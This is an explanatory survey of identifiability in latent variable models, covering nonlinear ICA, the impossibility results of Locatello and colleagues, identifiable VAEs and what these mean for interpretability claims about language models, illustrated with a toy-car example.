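# Identifiability of latent variable models, interpretability and out-of-distribution generalisation

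## Latent variable models and what it means to identify them

A latent variable model describes observed data as generated by hidden variables. Examples include factor analysis and many of the neural networks that generate images. The model is identifiable when the distribution of the observed data determines the hidden variables, apart from harmless ambiguities such as their order and units. Identifiability matters to anyone who wants to interpret the variables a model has learned, or to rely on the model for data unlike its training data.

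Suppose a data set holds pictures of one toy car. Two things differ from picture to picture: where the car stands and what colour it is. These are the hidden factors, z₁ and z₂, or z for short. Some process turns each setting of the factors into a picture x. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare such a process to a rendering program, which takes a description of a scene and returns pixels. In symbols,

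x = f(z), where z follows the distribution p(z).

The function f is called the mixing function. The prior p(z) describes how often each combination of position and colour occurs. If measurement adds noise, a conditional distribution p(x | z) replaces f(z), and the model's distribution of pictures becomes p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz. Theorists usually assume that f never maps two different settings of the factors to the same picture, because otherwise the picture would not determine the factors.

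The model is fitted to the pictures alone. A perfect fit makes the model's p(x) equal to the true one, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned factors have anything to do with position and colour. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, say that without such a guarantee, everything in the fitted model beyond p(x) is "generally, quite meaningless".

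*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a computer simulation of coin tosses. The program draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 with σ = 1 and μ = 2 with σ = 2 both give heads about 84% of the time, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. A model whose only parameter is the probability of heads avoids this problem, because the long-run frequency of heads determines that parameter.

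### The definition

A model with parameters θ is strictly identifiable if p(x; θ) = p(x; θ′) for every x implies θ = θ′. In the toy car example, θ is the pair of f and p(z). Strict identifiability is almost never achievable. For example, listing colour before position in z, and changing f to match, produces the same pictures. Researchers therefore prove identifiability up to a stated class of transformations.

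Suppose two models, (f, p) and (f′, p′), have the same distribution of pictures. Factor values z in the first model produce the picture f(z), and the same picture has factor values f′⁻¹(f(z)) in the second. The map h = f′⁻¹ ∘ f therefore takes the first model's factors to the second's. The model is identifiable up to a class G if h belongs to G for every such pair.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, proved that a map h is an ambiguity of a model exactly when it arises from two mixing functions that the model allows and turns one allowed prior into another. A researcher can therefore remove ambiguity by restricting the mixing function, the prior or both. Identifiability is a property of the model and, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, does not depend on the method of estimation.

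### How much ambiguity remains

*ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable energy-based models, points out that a proof of identifiability is useful only if the class G is narrow. Suppose picture A has factors (2, 1) and picture B has factors (2, 3), so the car is in the same place in both but has a different colour. A perfectly fitted model might return the following codes under each ambiguity.

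| Ambiguity | Example of an allowed map | Code of A | Code of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | (u, z₂ − u), where u = z₁ + z₂² | (3, −2) | (11, −8) |
| Affine | (2z₁ + z₂ + 1, z₁ + z₂) | (6, 3) | (8, 5) |
| Rotation | (0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂, 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂) | (1, 2) | (−0.2, 3.6) |
| Component-wise | (z₂³, −2z₁) | (1, −4) | (27, −4) |
| Permutation and scaling | (3z₂, −2z₁) | (3, −4) | (9, −4) |

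If the codes are identified only up to an arbitrary invertible map, they show that A and B differ and little else. According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), deep latent variable models in general have this ambiguity, but only for smooth maps.

Under affine identifiability, straight lines in the true factors stay straight in the codes. A picture with an intermediate colour, (2, 2), gets the code (7, 4), halfway between the codes for A and B, and a linear regression on a few labelled pictures would recover position and colour exactly. However, no single coordinate represents colour. Distances are not preserved either, since one unit of position moves the code by 2.24 and one unit of colour moves it by 1.41. If the codes are identified up to a rotation, distances are preserved, so A and B are 2 apart in both the true factors and the codes. Both code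 coordinates still change between A and B, although only the colour differs.

In the last two rows the second coordinate stays at −4, so a person comparing the codes can see that one factor has not changed. Component-wise identifiability does not determine the order of the coordinates, or the direction and spacing of each scale. The intermediate colour has the code 8, well below the midpoint of 1 and 27. With permutation and scaling alone, its code is 6, exactly halfway between 3 and 9, and only the naming and units of the coordinates remain undetermined. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, remark that there is no reasonable way to decide whether a horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left.

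Block identifiability applies when a factor, such as colour, consists of several numbers. Red-green-blue values and hue-saturation-value coordinates describe the same colours, and Reizinger and colleagues note that both produce identical images. A model that identifies blocks keeps the colour numbers separate from the position numbers but may transform the numbers within each block in any invertible way. If every block holds a single number, this is component-wise identifiability. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) warns that block identifiability alone does not ensure that an intervention on a block, such as clamping it to a fixed value, has the same high-level meaning in two different representations.

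These classes are only partly nested. Every rotation is an affine map, and every component-wise map is a block map. But neither the affine nor the block class contains the other, because an affine map can mix position with colour, while a block map can transform colour nonlinearly. The names also vary between papers. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), "affine-identifiability" means recovery up to order, scale and shift, a much stronger result than recovery up to an arbitrary affine map.

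How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy count a task as identifiable if its result is the same for all parameter settings that give the same data distribution. If the only remaining ambiguity is a rotation, finding the most similar picture is identifiable, but recolouring the car by changing one coordinate is not, because after a rotation the same change also moves the car.

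Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classic example of a model whose factors can be identified up to order and scale. It assumes linear mixing, x = Az, with statistically independent factors. If two factors are normal with equal variance, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. We can therefore rotate the factors and adjust the matrix A to compensate without changing the data distribution. The data also provide too few constraints to determine A, which has four unknown entries, because two variances and one covariance fully describe the shape of a two-dimensional normal distribution. If the factors are uniform instead, the cloud is a square, which looks different after a rotation of 30 degrees. ICA therefore assumes non-Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s as the origin of the proof that this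 assumption is sufficient. Nonlinear ICA replaces A with a general function f. Independence and non-Gaussianity are then no longer enough, and the model needs further assumptions.

### Statistical and structural identifiability

The two models in the definition could come from two training runs, or one of them could be the process that generated the pictures. Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" for the first case, where independent training runs reach the same representation up to a simple transformation. They use "structural identifiability" for the second, where the representation matches the factors that generated the data.

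Their definitions apply to any model with an encoder, a learned map from an observation to a code, and they include a tolerance ε because exact agreement is unrealistic for modern networks. Take any two encoders g and g′ that minimise the expected loss on the data distribution. The model is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to a group H of transformations if there is always some h in H with

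‖g − h ∘ g′‖ ≤ ε.

The norm is the largest distance between the two codes over all inputs, ignoring inputs of probability zero. With ε = 0.1, the two codes for a picture may differ by at most 0.1 after the transformation. For the structural version, let u(x) be the factor values most likely to have generated x. The model ε-nearly identifies u up to H if every loss-minimising encoder g satisfies ‖h ∘ g − u‖ ≤ ε for some h in H.

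Structural identifiability is the stronger property. Two encoders that both match the truth must also match each other, at least roughly, provided that the transformations in H cannot stretch distances without limit. But encoders can match each other without matching the truth, which Nelson and colleagues illustrate with a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. If y equals x² plus noise and x is uniform between 0 and 1, every least-squares fit on unlimited data returns the line y = x − 1/6, even though the true relationship is quadratic.

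Getting from statistical to structural identifiability requires an assumption about the world, usually that the data arose in the way the model describes. Xi and Bloem-Reddy regard the belief in objectively real latent variables as a philosophical position, and prefer to judge a model by the tasks it can support. "The true factors" can be ambiguous even when the whole physical system is known. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) give the example of a circuit with a resistor, in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all measurable. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so temperature and current are enough to determine all four. A representation with two coordinates and one with four can therefore both be right, and the choice between them depends on what the user wants to do.

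### Identification and estimation

All these definitions assume unlimited data and training that reaches the minimum of the loss. Estimation concerns what can be recovered from a finite data set and a real training run. Ten tosses of an ordinary coin give a poor estimate of an identifiable probability, and more tosses improve it, but no number of tosses of the simulated coin separates μ from σ. The tolerance ε measures disagreement between encoders that have both reached the minimum of the expected loss, so it does not cover the additional error from finite data or incomplete training.

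The variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural latent variable model, needs an argument of each kind. Its decoder represents p(x | z), and its encoder returns a distribution q(z | x) over plausible factor values for a given picture. The likelihood p(x) is an integral over all settings of z, usually too costly to compute, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)], with z drawn from q(z | x).

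The two sides are equal only when q matches the model's posterior p(z | x). Khemakhem and colleagues therefore proved separate theorems about the model and about the VAE as its estimator. One set shows that a certain family of models is identifiable up to a stated class. A further theorem shows that, with infinite data, the VAE finds the true parameters up to that class if the encoder's family of distributions contains the true posterior and training maximises the bound over both encoder and decoder.

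None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. Reizinger and colleagues observe that the theory almost entirely lacks finite-sample analysis, and that models whose losses differ only slightly near the optimum can differ qualitatively. An identifiability theorem therefore rules out one reason for failure, but a model can still fail for ordinary reasons such as finite data and imperfect optimisation.

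### The mean correlation coefficient

Experiments that test how well a model recovers the true factors usually report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which requires data with known factors. The researcher computes the absolute correlation between every true factor and every learned coordinate, chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total, and averages over the matched pairs. A score of 1 means that every matched pair is perfectly correlated or anticorrelated. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) gives a current version of the formula.

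A lower score does not by itself show whether the codes mix the factors. If the two factors are independent standard normal variables, the rotation in the table mixes them but still scores 0.80, and the worst rotation, by 45 degrees, scores 0.71. Cubing each factor separately mixes nothing, yet it scores only 0.77 with the usual Pearson correlation. Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, gives 1 for the cubes. The appropriate measure for affine recovery is R², the share of variance in the true factors that a linear regression on the codes explains.

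High scores can also be misleading. Joshi and colleagues show that the MCC of a code that mixes the true factors approaches 1 when those factors are strongly correlated. Random codes can also score high in small samples, reaching 0.83 when there were as many coordinates as factors and twice as many samples as coordinates.

### Two promises

Identifiable models could be useful in two ways. First, their coordinates should keep their meaning across training runs. If a coordinate tracks colour in one run, some coordinate tracks colour in the next, so a person's label for it stays valid, and changing that coordinate changes only the colour. Second, the models might predict correctly outside the support of the training distribution, the set of values to which it gives probability. If the training pictures show red cars only on the left and blue cars only on the right, a model that has recovered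 position and colour separately might still handle a red car on the right. Identifiability alone does not guarantee this, because two decoders can agree on every picture in the training distribution and disagree about pictures outside it. Correct prediction there needs further assumptions about f. Reizinger and colleagues report that it can be proved for mixing functions with a suitable structure, but that most representation learning methods still fail on new combinations of familiar factors.

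## Proofs that unrestricted models cannot be identified, and what this means for interpretation

If a model may use any smooth, invertible mixing function, the data do not determine its factors. This is true even when we know that the factors are independent and know the exact distribution of each one. The simplest example uses only a rotation.

### Rotating a Gaussian prior

Suppose the toy car's position z₁ and colour z₂ are independent standard normal variables. A larger z₁ puts the car further to the right, and a larger z₂ makes it bluer. A plain generator draws z₁ and z₂ and renders the picture f(z₁, z₂). A rotated generator draws two other independent standard normal numbers, w₁ and w₂, and computes

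z₁ = 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ and z₂ = −0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂

before it renders f(z₁, z₂) in the same way.

The computed position has variance 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and so does the computed colour. Their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Since both are sums of independent normal variables, they have the same joint distribution as the position and colour in the plain generator, so each picture is equally likely under both generators. For example, the picture with z = (2, 1) has w = (1, 2), and these two points have the same density because the density of a standard normal pair depends only on the squared distance from the origin, which is 5 in both cases.

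The coordinates nevertheless mean different things. Raising z₂ by 1 only makes the car bluer. Raising w₂ by 1 makes the car bluer by 0.8 and moves it 0.6 to the right, while raising w₁ by 1 moves it 0.8 to the right and makes it redder by 0.6.

Rotating the factors by any other angle gives another generator that produces the same pictures. A neural network can represent each of these generators without a change in architecture, because its first layer already multiplies the inputs by a matrix, and that matrix can include the rotation. Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, where they call it factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that VAEs and many other deep generative models have the same problem because they assume Gaussian factors.

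### Why linear ICA avoids the problem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved that when the mixing is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to order and scale.

A proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues becomes very short for two factors with smooth densities that are positive everywhere. First rescale the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Only a rotation by some angle θ then remains unknown. Suppose that rotating the true factors gave new coordinates y₁ and y₂ that were also independent. With c = cos θ and s = sin θ, their density satisfies

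log p(y₁, y₂) = log p₁(z₁) + log p₂(z₂), where z₁ = cy₁ + sy₂ and z₂ = −sy₁ + cy₂.

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, the left side is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating it once by each variable gives zero. Doing the same on the right side gives

cs [(log p₁)″(z₁) − (log p₂)″(z₂)] = 0.

If cs = 0, the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, and the rotation only reorders the factors or flips their signs. Otherwise, the two second derivatives must be equal for all values of z₁ and z₂. Since z₁ can change while z₂ stays fixed, both derivatives must be constant. A density whose logarithm has a constant second derivative is Gaussian. A rotation that mixes the factors can therefore go undetected only if both factors are Gaussian.

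ICA algorithms can use the same fact to find the factors. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. The mixture 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ of two uniform factors has an excess kurtosis of −0.65, which is closer to 0 than that of either factor. An algorithm can therefore look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

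### Nonlinear mixing: independence is always available

Non-Gaussian factors no longer make the model identifiable when the mixing function is unrestricted. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions in this case. They extended a construction published by Darmois in 1952 that turns practically any continuous data into independent uniform variables.

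1. Replace the first observed variable x₁ by y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), its percentile rank as a number between 0 and 1. Percentile ranks are uniform.
2. Replace x₂ by y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), its rank among observations with the same x₁. This rank is uniform whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of y₁.
3. With more variables, continue in the same way, ranking each one among observations that agree on all the earlier ones.
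4. If the model requires factors with some other distribution, apply the inverse of that distribution function to each rank.

For example, a caller to a helpline waits for z₁ minutes and then talks for z₂ minutes, where the two times are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. The helpline records the total x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and the waiting time x₂ = z₁. Among calls of the same total length, the waiting time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to x₁, so its rank is y₂ = x₂/x₁, the share of the call spent waiting. The rank of the total is y₁ = 1 − (1 + x₁)e^(−x₁). The construction replaces the waiting and talking times with the total length and the share spent waiting, which are also independent.

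A call with 1 minute of waiting and 3 minutes of talking has ranks of 0.91 and 0.25. The fourth step turns these into 2.39 and 0.29, values of two new factors that have exactly the right exponential distributions. Increasing only the waiting time to 2 minutes changes both new factors, to 3.21 and 0.51.

Linear ICA would recover the waiting and talking times from these records, since exponential variables are not Gaussian. It could not recover the total and the share, because the recorded waiting time is their product and linear ICA allows only linear combinations. A model that allows products and other nonlinear functions permits both descriptions, so it does not single out either one.

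The result also depends on the order of the columns. If the helpline lists the waiting time first, the same procedure does return the waiting and talking times, up to a transformation of each, but the order of the columns carries no information about how the calls came about. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains that we can get more solutions by applying a linear transformation to the data before the first step, or by rearranging the uniform variables afterwards with a map that keeps them uniform. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that almost any function of the data could serve as the first independent component, since the construction can always produce a second component that is independent of it.

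### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

In the 2010s many researchers tried to learn disentangled factors by training VAEs on unlabelled pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem concerns a model with two or more independent factors z that have a density. It establishes that there are infinitely many invertible maps f, from the support of z to itself, with two properties:

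- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere, so a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z).

The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian rotation. It converts each factor to its percentile rank, converts the ranks to standard normal values, multiplies by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and reverses the two conversions. For example, factors uniform between 0 and 1 already equal their ranks, so the point (0.5, 0.841) has normal values (0, 1). Applying the rotation from the table, (0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂, 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂), gives (−0.6, 0.8), which converts back to (0.27, 0.79). Changing only the second factor, from 0.841 to 0.5, moves the result to (0.5, 0.5), so both coordinates change.

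Linear ICA can identify uniform factors because they fill a square, and a plain rotation would push the corners outside it. The square shape doesn't make unrestricted models identifiable, because the map in the proof bends the square so that the points stay inside and still fill it evenly.

If we replace z with f(z) in a generative model and adjust the mixing function to compensate, the distribution of pictures stays the same. A method that receives only pictures cannot tell the two models apart, so if its representation is disentangled with respect to the factors of one, it is entangled with respect to those of the other. Locatello and colleagues prove this only for independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. The argument also holds only if the model allows the adjusted mixing function, and a model that excludes it might still be identifiable.

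### From the proofs to claims about trained networks

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to research on the internals of large language models. Here the observed data are the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. A researcher fits a model that assigns new coordinates to the activations and hopes each coordinate stands for a concept.

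An autoencoder has an encoder r that compresses an input x and a decoder q that reconstructs it. Training minimises ‖x − q(r(x))‖². If we transform the code with any invertible map and undo the transformation before decoding, the error stays the same. One solution might have a coordinate for speech and another for music, while an equally good solution mixes speech and music in both. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues conclude that a coordinate has a fixed meaning only if all equally good solutions agree on it, apart from changes such as rescaling that do not mix coordinates. A VAE with a fixed prior allows fewer transformations, because they must preserve the prior, but Locatello and colleagues prove that the remaining ones can still mix all the coordinates.

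They state the argument in terms from causal inference. An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if it could be computed exactly. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. An estimand is identified if, within each class, it has the same value for every hypothesis. Xi and Bloem-Reddy apply this test to tasks. The plain and rotated car generators belong to the same class, but when only the colour changes by 1, the second coordinate changes by 1 in the plain generator and by 0.8 in the rotated one. No number of pictures can therefore determine the size of this change.

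New kinds of evidence can distinguish between models that were previously indistinguishable. The paper's example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the paper distinguishes three kinds of question about language models: what is correlated with what, what happens if we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Its example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

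| Kind of question | Example | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do activations in this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
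| Counterfactual | For one jailbroken prompt, which change in activations would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked on that prompt | The change works on other prompts |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Observation alone can't show that the activations under study affect refusal, because an earlier layer might detect, say, violent vocabulary and affect both. Intervening on the activations tests their own effect, but doesn't show whether other parts of the network could produce the same behaviour. The distinction between the last two rows is less clear. A researcher can rerun one prompt with one activation changed, which seems close to a counterfactual, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list when interventions and counterfactuals coincide as an open question.

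A successful intervention does not show what a coordinate means either. In the rotated generator, raising w₂ always makes the car bluer, but it also moves the car. An experimenter who measured only colour would report complete control over it and miss the movement. Similarly, a vector that makes a language model refuse may change other things that nobody measured.

The study used language models to compare 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, to see how often papers go beyond their evidence. In about 53% of cases, the wording could suggest a stronger kind of claim than the method supports. That figure depends heavily on how verbs such as "encodes" are read. The study counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only "can be decoded from". Leaving out the claims that counted only because such verbs are read this way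 lowers the figure to 47%. Agreement between the models was moderate. The study measured wording and did not test whether the papers' findings were correct.

### Judging a method by its usefulness

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability methods by their results. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this in a 2025 essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and measure progress by behaviour on those tasks. The approach has had some successes. Chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts extracted from a chess program, and adding a vector to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests.

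The mathematics also partly supports the pragmatists, because many tasks do not need separate coordinates. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that affine identifiability is enough for classification and block identifiability is enough for steering a model, but that editing an individual piece of knowledge requires component-wise identifiability.

They object that success on a proxy task means little for the real goal unless it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. If every blue car in the test pictures is on the right, a detector of position can pass as a detector of colour, but it will fail on a blue car on the left. They cite edits to language models that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, and classifiers of activations that failed on a new distribution. With an identifiability theorem, a researcher would know beforehand which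 assumption to check, such as whether colour and position vary separately in the data.

A pragmatist could answer that nobody needs a theorem to think of testing a blue car on the left. The paper acknowledges that extensive robustness testing partly solves the problem, and leaves to future work whether its framework can predict failures in advance. Hyvärinen and colleagues, who proved several of the main theorems for nonlinear ICA, also caution that the components of deep models are often very difficult to interpret, and that the practical successes of nonlinear ICA do not yet prove that identifiability was responsible. For now, the case for requiring identifiability is strongest when a method must work in conditions that nobody can test beforehand.

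### Inductive biases

Another reply is that the proofs do not distinguish between solutions that fit equally well, but the architecture, the optimiser and any penalties in the loss make real training far more likely to reach some of these solutions than others. These influences are called inductive biases, and they might lead a network to good coordinates even though bad ones would fit just as well.

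Locatello and colleagues accept that this could happen, since real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. But the bias must also match the process that produced the data. The plain and rotated generators produce identical pictures, so the same training procedure tends to find the same codes for both. If it reliably finds z₁ and z₂, those are the true latent variables only when the plain generator produced the pictures. A strong enough bias can therefore provide statistical identifiability, with every training run reaching the same codes, without structural identifiability.

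It is reasonable to believe that the world is more like the plain generator, because moving a car and painting it are separate processes. That belief is an assumption about the data, and Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions explicitly. The biases of existing methods were not dependable in their experiments, where random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

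Joshi, Mueller and colleagues likewise count inductive biases as a legitimate source of identifiability, alongside interventions and natural variation in the data. But they reject the inference that a useful bias guarantees a unique solution. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, favour codes in which few coordinates are active, but several sparse codes can fit about equally well. Proving uniqueness also requires assumptions about the data.

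One method learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. It provably recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if they change in sufficiently varied combinations. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, it cannot separate them. Even successful recovery does not establish whether the language model uses the concepts in its own computation. Testing that requires an intervention.

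## Theorems for static data: auxiliary variables and mixture priors

The impossibility proofs apply to data from a single distribution. Many data sets have several parts, such as pictures from different places or scans from different groups of patients. If the distribution of the factors differs between the parts while the mixing function stays the same, a model has to fit every part with one mixing function, and far fewer models can do that.

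Suppose a photographer takes pictures of the toy car in several rooms and records the room u with each picture. The room is an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity that changes the distribution of the factors. In the first room, position z₁ and colour z₂ are independent standard normal variables, so the plain and rotated generators produce the same pictures. In the second room, the position has a standard deviation of 2. The rotated generator's factors, w₁ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ and w₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, would need a correlation of 0.58 to reproduce that room's pictures. A model that draws its factors independently in every room cannot do this, so pictures from the second room rule out the rotation. Ruling out every nonlinear alternative generally takes more rooms.

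### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem and colleagues proved how much variation is enough for the following model:

x = f(z) + ε, where p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Cᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

In the second formula, the factors are independent given u, and each belongs to an exponential family. Each factor has k functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics. The auxiliary variable u affects the factor's distribution only through their coefficients λᵢⱼ(u), and Cᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. For a normal factor with mean μ and variance σ², the statistics are z and z², and the coefficients are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), so k = 2.

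The theorem for n factors makes four assumptions:

- The mixing function f is injective, so two settings of the factors never give the same noiseless picture.
- The noise ε is independent of the factors and has a known distribution whose Fourier transform is nonzero almost everywhere. Normal noise satisfies this.
- The statistics of each factor are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent.
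- There are nk + 1 values of u, from u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the nk differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent.

Now take two models with the same distribution of pictures for every u. If they assign the factor values z and z̃ to the same picture, then

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The statistics are therefore identified up to an affine map.

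For two normal factors whose means and variances both change, n = 2 and k = 2, so the theorem requires five rooms. The rooms below are sufficient, where N(1, 1) is the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1.

| Room | Position | Colour | λ(u) − λ(u₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | reference |
| 1 | N(1, 1) | N(0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | N(0, ½) | N(0, 1) | (0, −½, 0, 0) |
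| 3 | N(0, 1) | N(1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | N(0, 1) | N(0, ½) | (0, 0, 0, −½) |

Adding rooms does not help if they vary in the wrong way. Suppose that in each room, position has the same mean and variance as colour. The differences are then never linearly independent, and a rotation of the factors remains undetectable however many rooms there are. In general, the condition fails only if the coefficient vectors of all the rooms lie in a flat subset with fewer than nk dimensions.

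The proof has four steps.

1. **Remove the noise.** Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of the noiseless distribution by that of the noise. Dividing by the noise's transform shows that the two models also agree on the distribution of f(z) for each u.
2. **Change variables.** With z = f⁻¹(x), the log density of a noiseless picture is log J(x) + Σᵢ log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − Σᵢ log Cᵢ(u) + T(z)·λ(u), where J(x) accounts for the way f stretches volume. The other model gives the same total with its own functions.
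3. **Subtract a reference condition.** Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the equation for another condition uₗ cancels J and Q, which do not depend on u. This leaves T(z)·[λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀)] = T̃(z̃)·[λ̃(uₗ) − λ̃(u₀)] + bₗ, where bₗ is a constant.
4. **Invert the matrix.** Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences in λ. The nk equations together say that LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b. Since L is invertible, we can solve for T(z), which gives the theorem's equation with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ. The linear independence of the statistics then ensures that A is invertible.

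In the example, the third step compares how common a picture is in two rooms. The log of the ratio of a picture's density in room 1 to its density in room 0 is z₁ − ½, whatever the mixing function, so the comparison measures the car's position, z₁. For example, a picture with z₁ = 1.5 is about 2.7 times as common in room 1 as in room 0.

### When the factors separate

The matrix A could still mix position with colour, but it cannot when the factors are normal and their means and variances both change. By the theorem, z₁ and z₁² are then both linear combinations of z̃₁, z̃₁², z̃₂, z̃₂² and a constant. If z₁ contained a squared term, z₁² would contain a fourth power, and if z₁ contained both z̃₁ and z̃₂, z₁² would contain their product. Neither term is in the combination, so z₁ is a multiple of just one of the other model's factors, plus a constant. The same holds for z₂, so the factors are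 identified up to order, scale and shift.

Khemakhem and colleagues proved more generally that each factor is recovered separately when k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough. With k = 1, whether the factors can be separated depends on the statistic. If only the means of normal factors change, the factors can remain mixed, because when all the variances equal 1, every rotation of the factors gives another set of independent normal factors with changing means. If the means stay at 0 and only the variances change, the single statistic is z², and three rooms are enough to separate position from colour.

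### Learning from shuffled pairs

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, had already proved a related result for a method that trains a classifier and never computes a likelihood. The method starts with the real pairs of picture and room, (x, u). It then shuffles the rooms to make a second data set in which each picture has a random room. A neural network learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones using a score of the form

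r(x, u) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u),

and it estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). The features hᵢ(x) are the estimated factors. Each function ψᵢ receives only one feature, along with the room.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is log p(x | u) − log p(x). The volume factor J(x) appears in both terms and cancels, as it does in the proof for the identifiable VAE. This leaves Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u) − log p(z), where qᵢ is the log density of factor i given u.

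As in the proof for linear ICA, differentiating the score with respect to two different features gives zero. Differentiating the other expression gives an equation in 2n unknowns, which describe how the true factors depend on that pair of features. With 2n + 1 sufficiently different values of u, subtracting the equation for one reference value from the others leaves 2n equations that force all the unknowns to be zero, so each factor depends on a single feature.

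This theorem gives component-wise identifiability without requiring exponential families. The learned features must be an invertible function of the picture, although the method worked in simulations that did not enforce this. "Sufficiently different" here is a requirement on the first and second derivatives of qᵢ that exponential families with k = 1 cannot meet. For exponential families in general, a separate theorem in the paper needs nk + 1 conditions and recovers the statistics up to a linear map.

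The main theorem also appears to cover normal factors with changing means and variances, although the paper says they are too simple for it. The derivatives of qᵢ are λ₁ + 2λ₂z and 2λ₂, which vary enough whenever the coefficients λ satisfy the condition for the identifiable VAE. Both theorems therefore require five rooms to separate two such factors.

### Mixture priors when nobody records the labels

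If the photographer loses the list of rooms, the factors follow a mixture of the distributions in the individual rooms. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, proved that the model can still be identifiable if the mixing function has a suitable form. Their prior is a Gaussian mixture,

p(z) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

with an unknown number of clusters, each with its own weight, mean and covariance matrix. Their mixing function is piecewise affine, which means that it divides the space of factors into regions and applies one affine map in each. Neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, compute functions of this kind.

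The mixing function must also be weakly injective, which has two parts:

- Somewhere among the pictures that f can produce, there is a small neighbourhood in which every picture comes from exactly one setting of the factors.
- The pictures that come from infinitely many settings have measure zero among all those that f can produce.

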